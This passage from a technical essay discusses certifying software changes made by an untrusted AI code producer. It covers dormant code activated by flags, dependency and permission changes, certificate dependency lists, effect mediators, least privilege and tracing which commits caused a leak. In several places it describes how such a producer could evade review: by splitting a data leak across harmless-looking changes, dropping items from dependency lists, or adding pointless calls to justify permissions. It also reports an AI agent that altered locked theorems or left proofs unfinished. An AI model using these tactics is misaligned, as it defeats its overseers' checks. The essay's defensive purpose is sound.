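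D meets the first two conditions, and change B, which widened the list of addresses, meets the third. Turning a flag off can count too, because the code for "off" starts to run. Permission changes can also have surprising effects. Cloudflare (2025) reports that a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used by its bot-detection system and led to a global outage in November 2025.

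Someone has to analyse a change to tell whether it meets these conditions, so every change to settings, dependencies or permissions needs at least a quick first check, including the many that turn out to activate nothing.

### The Google Cloud outage

Google's June 2025 outage occurred when dormant code was activated by a change that was rolled out with less care than the code itself. According to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reprinted in full as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google had released the faulty Service Control code region by region in May, but the policy data that activated it in June reached every region within seconds because Google manages usage quotas globally. The code had no error handling for the blank fields in that data, so it crashed everywhere.

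Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had shipped the code with an emergency switch, which was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere within 40. In some larger regions, the restarting servers then overloaded the database they depended on, and one region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover.

Google promised to spread such data gradually, with time to detect problems, and to put every change to critical programs behind a flag that is off by default. These flags create more dormant code and move the risk to the moment when somebody turns one on, so they help only if Google properly tests the code with the flag on. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) asks how Google can know that a flag would have exposed the fault in staging, when the fault took two weeks to appear in production. The question is fair,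 since the crash needed the blank fields as well as the new code.

A certificate for the May release could have stated that no region held policy data that would trigger the new checks. It would have lapsed when the first such policy was added, and trying that policy in one region would probably have revealed the crash.

### Certificates that list their assumptions

The certifier can turn this into a general procedure:

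1. Each certificate comes with a list of what it rests on: settings, library versions, known callers, entry points and permissions.
2. When somebody proposes a change, a tool compares the items it alters with every list.
3. Any certificate with a match lapses for the proposed system.
4. The certifier checks the system as it would be after the change, and either issues new certificates or refuses.
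5. The change takes effect only if the certifier has approved it.

Write L(c) for the list that belongs to certificate c, and I(δ) for the items that change δ alters. The certificates that lapse are those for which

L(c) ∩ I(δ) ≠ ∅

Keeping the others is safe only if the lists are complete, meaning that whenever two systems agree on every item in L(c), c is true of both or of neither. An unnecessary item adds some extra checking, but a missing one can leave a false certificate in force.

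For change D, which alters only the export flag, the comparison gives these results:

| Certificate | What it rests on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A: the helper adds no behaviour | at first, that nothing calls it; since C, that the flag is off | lapses |
| B: the wider address list is harmless | no code that can run sends an unredacted record | lapses, if the list includes the flag |
| C: the new call is harmless | the flag is off | lapses |
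| An older one: `redact` removes private details | the code of `redact` | stays valid |

The certificate for B is the difficult one, because B has nothing to do with exports and the flag did not exist when B arrived. The certificate depends on a fact about the rest of the service, which was true at first because the helper had no caller and later because the flag was off. The certifier therefore had to update B's list as well when C arrived. A list of only the settings in B's own text would miss D.

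Unable to rely on the three certificates, the certifier analyses P₃ with the flag on. It finds the path from `handle_request` through `export_records` and the helper to an outside address, and refuses D. The flag stays off, so the old certificates remain valid for the running service.

The safest place to enforce step 5 is the system that stores the settings, which can refuse any new value that lacks a certificate. If the check fails to run, the old value then stays in place. Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025) describes a case where the change went ahead instead. In May 2025, three weeks before the larger outage, a configuration change turned off a feature flag by mistake. The safety checks that should have forced a gradual rollout did not trigger, and customers had problems for 8 hours and 42 minutes.

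Certifiers need lists unless they can recheck the whole codebase after every change, and most can't. Checking the proofs for the small xv6 kernel takes 81 minutes, and a busy service may change its settings many times in that period.

### Flags and configuration files

*Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how companies respond to incidents, concludes that configuration changes are as risky as code changes but are often tested less and released less carefully. *Configuration Testing* (2019) reports that Facebook engineers committed more configuration changes than code changes, thousands a day.

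The usual safeguard is review, in which a colleague reads the edit and a tool confirms that the new value has the right form. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020) explain in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* that review misses many problems because the fault is often in the program, and a valid new value exposes it. In one case, an operator of Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets, changed an authorization setting from "false" to "true". The new value was valid, so a reviewer would have had no reason to object, but it sent execution into a branch with an unknown bug, which appeared only when somebody later refreshed a queue.

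The researchers' remedy is to run the program's tests with the configuration values about to be deployed. Ordinary tests use default values or values chosen by the test's author. The researchers' tool converts such a test into a "ctest", which takes its values from the proposed configuration. If the original test works with only one value of a setting, the tool doesn't use it to check that setting. When somebody submits a change, the system runs only the ctests that use at least one of the changed settings, which is the same matching rule as L(c) ∩ I(δ) ≠ ∅.

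The researchers produced 7,974 ctests from the existing tests of five cloud systems and tried them on 64 real failures caused by configuration changes. The ctests detected 62 (96.9%). The original tests came from the older versions in which users had reported the failures, so developers could have caught the failures at the time. Ctests also found 10 bad settings in 92 published configuration files, and converting the tests exposed 14 previously unknown bugs, 12 of which developers confirmed.

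These results are impressive for accidents, but they don't fully carry over to an untrusted producer. A ctest detects only what its author thought to check. A test of the export feature might pass because the record arrives, even though the record still contains private details. The certifier should therefore make every test that sends data also check that any record leaving the company has gone through redaction, and the producer shouldn't be able to edit that check. *Failures and Fixes* also warns that test environments are simpler than production and often out of date, so a passing test may use the right flag but the wrong data.

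A staged rollout avoids this problem by trying the change on a few real machines first. Meta's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* describes AutoCanary, a system that applies a new configuration to a small part of a service, compares the health of those machines with the rest, and blocks the change if they do worse. Service owners first had to list the configurations that could affect their service. The lists were inaccurate, partly because services use libraries that read their own configurations, and partly because the owners had to keep the lists up to date. Meta replaced the lists with automatic tracking of which service reads which configuration. The owners were trying to protect their own services and still got the lists wrong, so a certifier can hardly rely on lists from an AI producer.

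AutoCanary also had trouble with false alarms. If a safe change must pass n independent checks, and check i passes safe changes with probability pᵢ, the change gets through with probability

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

In a hypothetical example from Meta, a harmless change has an 86% chance of passing three fairly reliable checks. Adding three more, one of them very unreliable, lowers that chance to 23%, and dropping the unreliable one raises it to 76%. Meta now tests each check by running it on a configuration that no service reads, which can't do any harm, and skips checks that fail this test too often. It has since had one large incident that a skipped check might have caught. That is a reasonable trade-off for a company trying to limit outages, but a certifier dealing with an untrusted producer should repair an unreliable check, or block the changes that depend on it until it is repaired.

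For a privacy policy, staged rollout can only be an extra precaution. Servers that leak records don't crash or slow down, so their health would look normal. And if the first few machines leak, the service has already broken the policy.

### Dependency updates

An update to a library can bring in thousands of lines of new code through a single changed version number. The first requirement is to pin versions by recording the exact version of every library in a file in the codebase. Every update is then an edit to that file, so it goes to the certifier, and every certificate that relies on the library lapses. If the project accepts "the latest version" instead, the program can change without anyone submitting anything.

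Rechecking every update in depth takes a lot of work, so some tools help identify the updates that most need attention. Google's *Capslock* (2023) announced a program for the Go language that traces calls from a package to privileged operations in the standard library and lists the package's capabilities, such as reading files or using the network. A library for formatting dates should need none of these, so reviewers should investigate an update that gives it network access.

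Such reports are useful only if updates rarely add capabilities. McClintock and Dethridge, in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev*, found that fewer than 2% of version updates to Go packages do. A service that made 200 typical library updates a month would get fewer than four alerts. Listing all of a package's capabilities instead of just the new ones would be far less informative, since 9% of Go packages depend indirectly on the standard package for running other programs.

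The capcheck tool from git-pkgs builds this comparison into the approval process. The team stores a list of the program's current capabilities in a file next to the code. If a patch or update adds a capability, the build fails and the tool prints the chain of calls responsible. In its documentation's example, an image-processing library has given a web application the ability to run other programs. An AI producer must not be able to update the stored file by itself, because the build would then pass despite the new capability.

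The tool can report no new capabilities even when an update changes what the software does with data. The customer-record service already uses the network, so the tool would not flag a library that starts sending records to a different destination. It would also miss the earlier example of a "redact" setting that stops removing addresses. McClintock and Dethridge point out that the results also depend on the build, so a report made on one operating system may omit code for another. The certifier should run the tool on the build it will release, examine an update more closely if there is an alert, and still carry out the usual check if there is none.

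Tools in this area also tend to focus on third-party code. Mozilla's cargo vet, for example, generally treats the project's own code as trusted, which is the code an AI producer would write.

### Approvals that lapse when their basis changes

Human approvals go out of date in the same way as proofs, and *ProofPatch* provides the most precise mechanism so far for detecting when this happens. The tool is for mathematics in Lean, where the proof checker confirms that a theorem follows but a person has to judge whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. When a reviewer accepts a statement, the tool stores a receipt with hashes of the statement, of every project definition that its meaning directly or indirectly depends on, and of the environment, including the versions of Lean and every package. If any of these changes in substance, the statement goes back to the reviewer.

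The running example in the paper is a function called `clamp`, which moves a number into a given interval. A second function, `score`, uses it to keep scores between 0 and 100. Reviewers have judged six theorems about such functions, giving seven receipts in all, and have locked some statements and one definition so that no patch may alter them. The paper then applies six patches, one at a time:

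| Patch | Receipts kept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite `clamp` so that it behaves differently on empty intervals | 1 of 7 | blocked |
| Rewrite `clamp` in an equivalent form | 7 of 7 | accepted |
| Rename the variables inside `clamp` | 7 of 7 | accepted |
| Rename a theorem | 7 of 7 | accepted |
| Replace a proof with a placeholder | 7 of 7 | blocked |
| Weaken a theorem from "at most 100" to "at most 101" | 6 of 7 | blocked |

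The first patch is the closest to an activation event. It changes one line and every proof in the file still works, but six reviews lapse, including those of two theorems about `score` whose text never mentions `clamp`. The certificate for change B should likewise lapse when the export flag changes, because it depends on the flag through several intermediate facts. Receipts alone are not enough for the fifth patch. The statements haven't changed, so all the reviews are still valid, and a separate check has to detect that a proof is missing.

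A larger test used 229 pairs of consecutive versions of files from Mathlib, Lean's main library, with an invented receipt on every theorem. Of 12,898 receipts, the tool sent back 118 for a new review. The text of the statement was unchanged in 78 of those, so a reviewer who looked only for edited statements would have missed them. Sending back every theorem in an edited file would have missed nothing, but it would have sent back all 12,898. The best compromise using only the text sent back 1,831 and still missed one.

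The researchers defined a relevant change as the kind their tool computes, so the tool was bound to make no errors in this comparison. The small number of reviews that lapse is more informative. If certificates for ordinary software lapsed as rarely, the certifier could carefully recheck all the affected ones.

Dependencies are harder to trace in ordinary software, though. Lean's checker works out exactly which definitions a statement uses, whereas a call graph for a Python service may lack many of the real calls. The tool also invalidates every receipt when Lean or any package changes version. In an early version of the tool, even two edits that only removed an import invalidated 88 receipts. A service that updates a library every day would need a separate entry for each library, or its certificates would lapse daily.

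The researchers also tested the tool against an AI agent, Qwen3.5-122B. In some tasks they altered a theorem, usually making it false, then locked it and told the agent to prove it. Across all 344 runs, the agent returned 13 files that changed a locked statement or left a proof unfinished, and the tool rejected all 13.

### Minor and major changes under the Common Criteria

Security certifiers had to decide which changes need a new check long before AI models wrote code. The Common Criteria are an international standard under which independent laboratories evaluate products such as smart cards. Under CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the developer of a certified product that has changed writes an impact analysis, and the certification authority decides whether the change is minor or major. If it is minor, the old certificate also covers the new version, generally for up to two years from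 certification. If it is major, an independent evaluator must re-examine the product, reusing whatever earlier results still apply.

Some of these rules suit a patch certifier well. According to them, a small edit can have far-reaching effects, and nobody can predict the effect of a bug fix from its description. They also require re-evaluation when a set of minor changes has a major combined effect, as changes A to D do. Japan's certification body, IPA, applies this by asking developers to consider the total change since the original certification as well as the latest step. A certifier who compared P₄ with P₀ would see the helper, the open network, the call and the flag together.

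The weakness is that the developer does the analysis. CCDB openly assumes that authorities have an appropriate level of trust in the developer and its evidence. An AI producer could describe D as a routine setting, and the authority would have to notice from the producer's own report that the combination is dangerous. The rules also suggest that a change outside the certified product's boundary is likely to be minor if the interface stays the same. If the producer drew that boundary around the code and left out the flag store, D would probably qualify as minor. Certifiers have updated the rules since 2021, and *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, follows a version from February 2024.

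The EU's current definitions are stricter about changes whose effect is unknown. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), a change to the product or its environment is minor if it "does not adversely impact" the assurance in the certificate, and major if it "may" do so. A change whose effect nobody has established therefore counts as major, which is the right default for an untrusted producer. The definitions also cover the environment in which the product operates, so they still apply to a setting that has been moved out of the codebase.

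### Emergencies, frequent changes and incomplete lists

Some switches have to work within seconds, such as one that turns off a feature an attacker is exploiting, and operators won't want to wait for a new certificate before using them. Certifying both positions of such a switch beforehand, as part of covering all the permitted settings, avoids the delay. The certificate then stays valid when somebody uses the switch.

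This preparation matters because turning something off can cause an accident. Cloudflare (2025) describes an outage on 5 December 2025 that began during work to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. Engineers tried to disable an internal testing tool with a "killswitch" that they had often used before, but never on this type of rule. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but code that ran afterwards tried to read the rule's missing result and failed, because of a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. The change spread through the network in seconds and, for roughly 25 minutes, affected customers who account for about 28% of the HTTP traffic that Cloudflare serves.

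A certificate for the killswitch would have had to cover every type of rule it could apply to. The testing tool had no effect on customer traffic, so its removal was not urgent and could have gone through the slower system Cloudflare was using for the main change that day. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* reports that most internal configuration changes now roll out gradually, with automatic reversal if something goes wrong.

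Restoring the previous settings, another common response to an emergency, can be unsafe. Suppose the certifier established Safe(P₁₀, s), and the team has since merged five patches and changed the settings. Returning to s would run P₁₅ with s, a combination nobody has checked. The certifier can avoid this by always keeping one fallback configuration certified for the current code. If operators still need a setting that no certificate covers, the system can allow it for an hour and alert the certifier at once, but this accepts the risk of a violation during that hour. Similarly, for urgent fixes, the EU scheme allows a certificate to include a patching process that the evaluators have assessed in advance, according to the copy of its rules at Lexaris.

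At peak times, Meta's engineers and automated systems make several sets of configuration changes per second, and no certifier could recheck a large service that often. Comparing lists is much faster. *ProofPatch* typically needs about 10 milliseconds to compare two versions of a file that it has already indexed, although preparing a file takes 13.5 seconds. Certificates that cover ranges of values remove most of the remaining work. For example, a certificate that holds for any timeout between 1 and 60 seconds stays valid when an operator changes the timeout from 10 to 20. The certifier can also check several waiting changes as a batch, as long as they take effect together. A flag that changes every hour and invalidates important certificates each time is a good candidate for a certificate that covers both positions.

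The hardest objection is that the procedure fails if the producer can leave items off the lists. For example, if it can omit "the export flag is off" from the list for change C, the certificate stays valid after D. The certifier must therefore work out the lists from the code. The producer may suggest additional items but shouldn't be able to remove any.

Tracking which settings a program reads while it runs, as Meta does, misses the settings that only dormant code reads, because that code has never run. Suppose the export code takes its destination from a setting that nothing else uses. Run-time records would include the flag but not the destination, so the list would omit the setting that determines where the export goes. An analysis of the source can find both, provided it can follow how the code looks up its settings, and the certifier can reject patches in which it can't. The certifier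 can also recheck the entire system every night without using the lists. If that check fails when every certificate was still good according to the lists, at least one list was incomplete, and the certifier has to repair the tool that computes them before trusting it with the next change.

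## Limiting permissions and checking effects at run time

Most of the remedies so far depend on somebody analysing the code correctly before it runs. If a call graph lacks one call, or a certificate's list lacks one setting, the helper can still leak records. Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* that certification should not be relied on when the code's author may be hostile and nobody can undo the code's effects. They would let untrusted code run, but it could only propose effects, such as disk writes. A fixed program called the mediator would perform a proposed effect if the specification calls for it.

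Hu and colleagues consider systems code that an AI model rewrites for each new device or workload. They accept that a proof can make such code safe, as in proof-carrying code. But the proof relies on assumptions about the hardware, the compiler and the match between the proved program and the running one, and if any of these is false, its guarantee fails without warning. Every rewrite also needs a new proof, whereas the mediator stays the same. In the xv6 project, agents usually repaired the proofs quickly after an update, which weakens this last point, but most services are far larger than xv6.

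### A disk write to the wrong block

Hu and colleagues use the example of a disk driver, which turns the operating system's requests into commands for the disk. Suppose a request is to write eight blocks of data from a memory buffer to the disk, starting at block 100.

1. The mediator keeps the request and passes it to the driver.
2. The driver looks up the few facts that the specification lets it see, such as which slots in the disk's command queue are free. It also receives a token, which it can't forge, for this request.
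3. The driver proposes a command and hands back the token.
4. The mediator checks the token, then compares the operation, block number, length and buffer with the request it kept. The driver may choose only the queue slot, which has to be free.
5. If everything matches, the mediator issues the command, reads the result and reports it to the system. Otherwise it issues nothing.

Suppose the driver proposes writing to block 200, which would destroy whatever is stored there. The hardware that protects memory would allow the write because the buffer is the right one. A safety monitor without access to the request would also allow it because 200 is a valid block number, and the driver's tests may never have covered this case. The mediator rejects the write because the request was for block 100. Each token works only once, so the driver also can't use one request to make two writes.

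This is a position paper. Hu and colleagues have not built the mediator, proved anything about it formally or measured its speed. The check should add little overhead for a disk driver because the mediator stores little state, but every effect has to wait for a single lock. They concede that it is reasonable to doubt whether the overhead is acceptable even for drivers.

### Why the time of activation stops mattering

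Let e be a proposed effect, q the request behind it and m the mediator's own records. The mediator follows one rule:

perform e only if Spec(e, q, m)

This rule doesn't refer to the program or its flags, so the answer is the same whether the code proposing e has run every day for years or has just run for the first time, and regardless of who activated the code or how.

In the customer-record service, the code would propose sending a specific record to a specific address. When change D turns on the export flag, the helper proposes sending an unredacted record outside the company, and the mediator blocks it. The certifier doesn't need a list of what each certificate depends on, and this works even if D came from a dashboard the certifier has never seen.

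The mediator shouldn't rely on the code to report that a record is redacted, just as it doesn't rely on the driver to report the block number. Instead, the code could name only the record and the address, and the mediator could fetch and redact the record. The certifier then has to protect the mediator, the specification and everything they use, including the list of private fields. A change to any of these is still an activation event.

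An ordinary firewall checks only whether the service may connect to this address. After change B, that connection is always allowed, so the firewall lets the helper's message through. The mediator also checks whether this record should go there in this form.

### Six conditions for mediation

Hu and colleagues list six conditions that a system has to meet. The table applies them to the customer-record service.

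| Condition | What the mediator needs | In the customer-record service |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | to tell from a single effect which operation it belongs to | a proposal to send a named record, not a stream of encrypted bytes |
| Observable inputs | to see everything the specification refers to | the record's fields, the address and the list of internal addresses |
| Correlatability | to group effects into operations and put them in order | a record sent in ten pieces counts as one |
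| Completeness | to control every path to the outside | no other network connection, and no shared folder that another program uploads |
| Enumerable outcomes | a complete list of possible results | sent, failed or partly sent |
| Explicit durability | a separate request for anything that must survive a crash | a request to save the log of what the service sent |

Legibility, observable inputs and correlatability depend on the kind of effect the code proposes. A driver's commands meet these requirements, but a file system's writes to individual disk blocks do not. The same write could be part of creating, deleting or renaming a directory, or it could be corruption. At that level, the mediator cannot see which user requested the write, and writes from different operations arrive mixed together. To interpret them, the mediator would have to reproduce much of the file system, which would make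 it about as hard to trust as the code it checks.

Engineers should therefore put the mediator at the same level as the specification. The customer-record policy is about records, so a mediator that inspects only network packets is at the wrong level.

The other three conditions are engineering problems, and completeness is probably the hardest to meet in an existing service. Engineers have to remove every connection that the code opens for itself, including those inside libraries, because one missed connection is enough for a leak.

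### What the mediator lets through

Hu and colleagues aim to guarantee that the specification allows every sequence of effects the code performs. An allowed sequence can still include harmful effects. For example, the driver may always pick the worst free slot. If the policy lets the service send redacted records to any payment firm, the code could send every customer's redacted record to a firm that needs only one.

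The guarantee also doesn't cover timing. Code that has read a private record could vary the delay between permitted messages, and an outsider who knew the pattern could slowly recover the data. The certifier can reduce this risk by denying code access to private fields it doesn't need.

An incomplete specification is a more ordinary problem. If the list of private fields omits phone numbers, the mediator will send out every phone number. Hu and colleagues point out that a mediator enforces even a faulty specification as written, so the AI producer must not write the specification unsupervised.

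The mediator can't keep the service running either. Untrusted code may propose nothing, or stall while other requests wait. Checking effects would not have prevented Google's outage in June 2025, for example, because the code crashed. Even when the mediator stops the helper's leak, the export feature fails on the day it launches. Certifying code in advance is therefore still useful, and Hu and colleagues agree that verified code would keep a service available more often because its proposals would usually be right.

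### What happens without change B

A company that can't rebuild its service around a mediator can still limit what the service is permitted to do. Change B only widens the list of addresses that the service may reach and contains no suspicious code, but it determines whether the helper can do any harm.

Let G₀ be the permissions before B, and assume that they let the service reach only internal databases. If the certifier refuses B and accepts the other three changes, the company runs P₀ ⊕ A ⊕ C with the flag on. A leak needs three things at once:

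flag on ∧ helper sends unredacted records ∧ outside address reachable

= true ∧ true ∧ false = false

The helper runs and tries to reach an outside address, but the network blocks the connection, so the helper doesn't make Safe(P₀ ⊕ A ⊕ C, on, G₀) false. Changes A, C and D are harmless under this policy, although the export feature doesn't work. They might not be harmless if the company also banned unredacted records from certain internal databases, because the helper could break that rule without change B.

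Refusing any one of the four changes would prevent the leak, but B is the easiest to judge. The certifier has to analyse code to see what is wrong with A or C, but only has to compare two address lists to see that B lets the service reach more addresses. The network must enforce the list, because a later patch can remove a check in the service's own code.

### Least privilege

Refusing B follows a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, that every program and user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors, and to reduce the number of programs that need auditing after a privilege is misused.

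Two of their other principles also apply to B. The first is that a system should refuse access unless permission has been given. A mistake in a list of permitted addresses usually blocks something and soon draws complaints, while one in a list of forbidden addresses lets something through and may go unnoticed. The second is that every access should be checked, and a system that remembers earlier answers must update them when permissions change. A service breaks this rule if it keeps a connection open after the company removes the address from the permitted list.

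In practice, applications often have more permissions than they need. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) examined 789 open-source applications for Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider. The applications consist of small functions that run on request, and each function can have its own permissions. The researchers' tool traced which cloud services each function calls and compared the permissions needed with those granted. It found excess permissions in 47.7% of the applications. The medians were 9 permissions granted and 1 needed. They are a safer guide than the averages, for which the paper gives conflicting figures.

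Grants as broad as change B's are common. In 354 of the applications, the developers had used a wildcard that applies a permission to every resource in the account. In 88.6%, all functions shared one set of permissions. One task-management application had five functions that each needed a single permission, but all five held the same six, so the function that lists tasks could also delete them.

Suppose the team behind B needs the customer-record service to contact a payment firm, and it permits that one firm by name instead of opening the whole network. If the permission belongs to the entire service, the helper can also send the firm an unredacted record, which the policy forbids. The company can avoid this by running the payment code as a separate program with its own permission. The helper can then reach only internal databases, and the certifier has to examine only the payment code.

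### Permissions need a present user

A certifier can refuse any permission that no running code needs yet. Google's *Program Policies* apply this rule to Chrome extensions, telling developers to request the narrowest permissions their features need and not to "future proof" a product by requesting a permission for a feature that does not exist yet. The rule suits browser extensions because any later update could use a permission the extension already holds.

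An update can mistakenly request a permission before the feature that needs it is active. In *1Password Beta Chrome Extension requires new permissions?*, EnerJi asked why an update to a password manager was requesting more access. A developer replied that the team was working on a new way for the extension to communicate with the main program. It was not active in that version, but the team had forgotten to remove its permission from the configuration file. Chrome had detected the added permission and warned the user.

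According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, when an update adds one of the more intrusive permissions, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the new permission. This warning requires no knowledge of the developer's plans. But other permissions trigger no warning, and Chrome may omit a warning when the extension also requests a broader permission. Users are also poorly placed to judge whether a feature needs a permission, so a patch certifier should make that decision itself.

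To do so, the certifier has to work out what the live code needs. The tool that Yeboah-Duako and Datta built follows calls from each function's entry point, so a helper without a caller would not justify a permission. It also keeps some permissions it finds no use for, in case it has missed a call. This is reasonable in a study that excludes malicious developers, but a certifier with an untrusted producer should require a visible use for each permission. The certifier should also ignore calls behind a flag that is off. Otherwise change C would justify outside access for the export feature before anybody had approved its launch.

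An AI producer could still add a pointless call to justify requesting a permission, just as it could add one to satisfy a reachability rule. But the certifier would then examine that call as live code.

### Withdrawing permissions that nobody uses

A program can keep a permission it once needed after the need has passed. Visontay and Jiang (2021), in *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*, describe how Android withdraws an app's sensitive permissions if the user hasn't opened the app for a few months. A Google spokesperson told The Register (2021) that the company kept the period vague so that developers couldn't game it. Such secrecy gives a certifier little protection, and developers can read the exact period on their own Android 12 devices.

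Android's rule depends on whether anyone uses the app, so a popular app can keep a permission it never uses. AWS tracks individual permissions instead. According to AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*, the service reports any permission that a program or user hasn't used for 90 days, repeats the check every 24 hours and can suggest a narrower policy. AWS says this kind of analyser evaluates only accounts and roles that have existed for the whole period, so new ones aren't checked at first.

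Neither rule would reliably catch change B. The payment code uses the network every day, so a single record of outside connections would show constant use. The certifier has to record each address separately and withdraw permission for those the service hasn't contacted. Even then, a producer can keep an address permitted by having the service send it a harmless message once a month. An unused permission may also be needed to restore the database after a disaster, so somebody should check before removing it.

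Permissions can also end with the task that needed them. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor that does this for coding agents. In one task, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from one file into another. It starts with access to the first file and its tests, requests access to the second when it needs it, and loses that access once the tests pass. The agent can't regain access just by asking again, because a new grant requires a new trusted event, such as a person's approval.

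Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions but never withdrew them. Both completed the tasks equally well. When the agents later tried to reuse an old permission, PORTICO refused all 10 attempts and the other version allowed all 10. The tests are few and their design nearly guarantees this result, but they show that withdrawing permissions doesn't have to interfere with the tasks.

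These permissions belong to the agent that writes the code, whereas B's belong to the finished service. The method would also work for a temporary need, such as moving records to a new supplier over a weekend. The company could grant access to one address for that job and withdraw it when the job ends. It should also set a deadline, in case an untrusted producer keeps the job from finishing.

### Checking that an edit grants no new access

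Permission policies are much simpler than programs, so a tool can often compare two versions exactly. Write Allow(G) for the set of all requests that policy G permits. An edit from G to G′ grants no new access if

Allow(G′) ⊆ Allow(G)

In November 2023, AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* announced a check of this kind. IAM (identity and access management) controls who may do what in an AWS account. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives an example in which the old policy lets people start and stop only virtual machines labeled with their own name. The new policy lists the same two actions but omits the label condition. A reviewer who compared only the actions would see no difference, but the check fails because people could now stop one another's machines.

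The address list in the running example isn't part of an IAM policy, but the certifier can compare the old and new lists in the same way, and more easily. Change B fails because it replaces a short list with every possible address. The certifier doesn't need a call graph to detect this, and the producer's explanation for the change doesn't affect the result.

If every edit passes, the permissions can never grow beyond the original ones:

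Allow(Gₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ Allow(G₁) ⊆ Allow(G₀)

A growing business will need exceptions, such as one for a new payment firm, and a person has to approve each one. Many small exceptions can add up to something like B. AWS also lets a security team compare each new version of the policy with a fixed reference policy, which sets the most that any version may allow. The producer must not be able to edit the reference policy.

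Another check fails if a policy grants any of a list of sensitive actions, such as turning off the audit log, and AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* includes one for public access. In AWS's example, the checks run on every pull request and post their results as a comment, which people use to decide whether to merge. If the producer is untrusted, the certifier should instead block the merge whenever a check fails.

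A check on pull requests misses changes that come from elsewhere. For example, many customers use ready-made policies that AWS maintains. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount that in December 2021, AWS accidentally changed one of these policies, which was supposed to reveal only information about stored files, so that it also gave permission to read the files. The policy changed without any customer editing it. The certifier can guard against this by checking every day that the policies in force match the versions it approved.

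Several policies may also apply to the same program. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* describes a separate analysis that calculates the total access they allow together. A certifier needs this total but can't rely on it alone. Suppose two policies each limit the service to internal addresses, and a request needs the approval of both. An edit that opens the first policy to every address leaves the total unchanged, so a comparison of totals passes. When somebody later loosens the second policy, the service can reach the whole internet. The first edit was a setup change made entirely of permissions, and the certifier would have caught it by also comparing each policy with its own previous version.

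## Tracing the cause and revoking certificates afterwards

If nothing stops change D, customer records leave the service, and someone eventually notices. The company should turn the export flag off at once. The certifier then has to work out which changes caused the leak and which of its certificates it can still rely on.

### Tracing lines back to their last edit

Most tools for finding the origin of a bug start from its fix. In 2005, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller proposed a method now known as SZZ, after their initials. It lists the lines that a fix deleted or changed and uses `git blame` to find the earlier commits that last modified them.

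The answer therefore depends on how the company repairs the leak.

| Repair | Lines it deletes or changes | Change that SZZ reports |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the export flag off | the flag's line in the configuration file | D |
| Replace the call to the helper | the call in `export_records` | C |
| Rewrite the helper so that it redacts | the line that sends the record | A |
| Add a redaction step before the call | none | none |

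None of these repairs leads to change B. The problem in the last row is common, as 87 of the 557 recent vulnerability fixes in the largest dataset by Qi and colleagues deleted no lines. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) points out that SZZ also can't find a bug-introducing change that added no lines. For example, a patch that only deleted a redaction step would leave no line that `git blame` could trace back to it.

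SZZ tends to select the last edit because `git blame` reports only the latest commit for each line. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two commits each write part of a faulty condition on the same line. The fix repairs both parts, but `git blame` reports only the later commit. Similarly, a developer who only reformats the helper can appear to have written it, although some versions of SZZ ignore cosmetic edits.

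*MAS-SZZ* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in Apache Syncope, a program for managing user accounts. Syncope had a list of fields that nobody should be able to search by. The list lacked users' security answers, so an attacker could work them out from search results. The last commit to edit the list had only removed an unrelated field. The vulnerability came from a commit two edits further back, in which a developer had created the list without the security answers. Cao and colleagues' AI agents found that commit by checking at each step whether the vulnerability was already present.

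Plain SZZ is not accurate enough to assign blame. On the 557 recent vulnerabilities, Qi and colleagues found that it identified the right commit in 42% of cases, and only 18% of the commits it flagged were right. Their method looks for the data that a fix protects and traces the code that uses it, which raised these figures to 73% and 29%. Their method was much better at identifying affected releases than exact commits, probably because a release contains many commits and flagging any of them is enough to identify it.

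AI agents are considerably better than earlier methods at finding the commit that introduced a bug. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, tested both on bugs from the Linux kernel, whose developers often record which commit introduced the bug they are fixing. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of its answers that are correct with the share of the correct commits it finds. The 2005 method scored 0.54, the best method from 2025 scored 0.64, and their simplest agent scored 0.81. That agent turns the fix into short search patterns and looks for them in the history of the affected files.

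However, the agent has to pick the commit that introduced the bug, which suits a bug with one origin. Another of Risse and Böhme's agents searches the history for the first version that contains the bug. In the running example, P₄ is the first version that leaks, so such a search would end at D and miss the three setup changes.

Higo and colleagues tested this weakness with 279 small artificial histories, 46 of which were designed to need two or three culprits. They ran four tools in nine configurations. The best configuration solved 11 of the 46, and none solved any of the other 35. Over all 279 histories, one popular tool was right 161 times, and a rule that always names the second commit was right 160 times. These results show that the tools can't be relied on when several changes are responsible, but artificial histories can't show how often the tools fail on real projects.

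Some causes are not in the commit history. *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* (2021) describes bugs caused by something outside a project, such as a change in an external service. *An extensive empirical study of inconsistent labels in multi-version-project defect data sets* (2021) gives the example of software that works until the system it runs on upgrades a library. The history also omits settings that staff change from a dashboard, so the certifier needs a dated log of settings, library versions and permissions as well as the commits.

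### Removing changes to see what happens

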